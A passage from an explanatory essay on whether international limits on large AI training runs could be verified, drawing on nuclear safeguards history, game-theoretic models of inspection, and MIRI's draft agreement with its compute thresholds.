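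The index uses abstract units, and Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect what they see as a consensus that detectors are ahead. They present the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. That caution is necessary because the result depends mostly on a growth rate that nobody has measured. If evasion doubled every two years in its early phase while detection stood still, evasion would overtake detection after about 2.6 years. Starting detection at 70 would delay this by only one more year, and starting evasion at 10 would delay it by two.

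An AI agreement may still fit the pattern of steady growth on one side and occasional steps on the other. Training methods improve continually, while inspectors get new powers when governments agree to them, which took six years after Iraq's covert program was discovered.

### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker reviewed agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Russian arsenals, and on nuclear testing. In each group, he found no known major failure by the strongest verification system in wide use. For the NPT, that system is inspections under an Additional Protocol. He concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large-scale AI training to ones that governments managed in the nuclear case.

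The absence of failures is only limited reassurance, because hardly any state has tested the system. Baker acknowledges that almost no state is known to have pursued a bomb while under a Protocol. His one exception is Iran, where inspectors found the unexplained uranium particles in 2019 and 2020. By the uniform-prior method, one detection in one attempt is compatible with a detection rate from about 16% to 99%. Even Iran is a doubtful example, because the IAEA has concluded that the program behind the particles ended in the early 2000s, around the time Iran first applied its Protocol.

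He also writes that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. This is true only if Iraq's unfinished crash plan to divert its safeguarded reactor fuel doesn't count as an attempt.

His advice holds despite these objections. He wants engineers to develop ways to check what chips have done without exposing the data on them, such as a tamper-evident log built into each chip. He also wants governments to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can widen quickly. The negotiators of 1970 and 1971 assumed that few countries could build a whole fuel cycle alone, and when that proved wrong, the IAEA needed a new agreement with each state to widen its powers.

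### Can inspectors see enough without seeing too much?

Skeptics have a deeper objection than the difficulty of finding small buildings. An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other open to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a model of this with two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state keeps the deal if:

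*[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two parties save by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring party can offer as a reward. G is what the cheater gains from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what the cheater can expect to gain.

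The inequality sets a minimum for τ. The faster a cheater can succeed, the higher that minimum is, so quick AI programs would need closer monitoring than slow nuclear ones. But monitoring also reveals where a country's assets are and how well it could defend them. Above some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If the minimum one side needs is higher than the maximum the other can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

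They argue that Iraq, one of their main cases, obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. This helps explain the false alarm of 2003, but it is less helpful for the years before Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995, when Iraq was hiding a great deal. Iran makes a similar complaint today, and a government has to decide which inspectors to admit before it can have proof that inspection data reached an attacker.

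*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, helps explain why so many countries accepted nuclear inspectors. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely each is used across the armed forces and the economy. Military and civilian nuclear uses are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or airfields.

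Arms control is hardest when a technology is used everywhere and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place cyber weapons and satellites in it. In 1984 the Reagan administration rejected a full ban on anti-satellite weapons because it could not verify one, and inspections intrusive enough to verify compliance would have exposed other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to face the same two problems, which they call "insurmountable".

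The difficulty of telling military from civilian uses matters less for an agreement that limits the size of training runs. If nobody may train above the limit, inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. But inspections could still expose sensitive information. The same data center may hold company secrets, military work and the private data of millions of people, so a government has far more to lose by letting a rival inspect it than by letting one inspect a nuclear fuel plant.

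Baker replies that governments have solved similar problems before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under a later treaty, New START, inspectors counted warheads on opened missiles while a soft cover hid the warheads' design. But the equivalent of the soft cover for AI chips was still a research project when he wrote.

### Why sign an agreement that a state might break?

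Supporters answer that an agreement only has to be better than the alternative, which it can be without ruling out all cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that developers are on course to build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it.

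Put in numbers, and again only as an illustration, suppose that an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that a successful cheat would carry the same risk. If one state tries and has a 25% chance of success, the risk falls to:

*10% × 25% = 2.5%*

With three attempts, the risk would be about 6%. On these assumptions, an agreement that fails to stop some secret projects still removes a good part of the danger. The case for an agreement is weaker if a secret project would take less care than an open one, or if the original risk is much smaller than 10%, as many people believe. Scher and colleagues also list drawbacks of an agreement, including lost benefits from AI, an end to the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

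Their draft, which sets the strictest of the proposed bans on training runs, at 10²⁴ operations, tries to close the gaps that the IAEA had before 1991. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips from the start, and the United States and China could each check the other independently. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. A cluster of exactly 16, working at the rate assumed earlier for larger ones, would take about two and a half years to reach the ban:

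*10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 78 million seconds*

So the size limit constrains cheaters somewhat even if nobody checks the smallest clusters. But a cheater could start from an existing model such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the draft's own figures took four to five times the banned amount of computation to train. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of finished models, and the same 16 chips would reach it in about three months.

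Scher and colleagues also insist on worldwide membership. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How far has diplomacy got?

Researchers and campaigners wrote these texts, and no government has adopted any of them. By 2024 Britain, the United States and others had formed a network of government institutes that test AI models, and there had been a series of international AI summits. Belfield saw these as possible first steps toward inspections. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they added a plan for building up to the agreement in stages. When Koopmanschap and Barten compared the options in 2026, all of them were still proposals.

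The nuclear system also grew in stages. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, partly because governments would not accept more until they had some experience with inspectors. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the agency's founding. Belfield thinks institutions for AI may likewise take years or decades to build. Scher and colleagues doubt there is that much time, because chips may spread and their supply chain may loosen until nobody can monitor the chips reliably.
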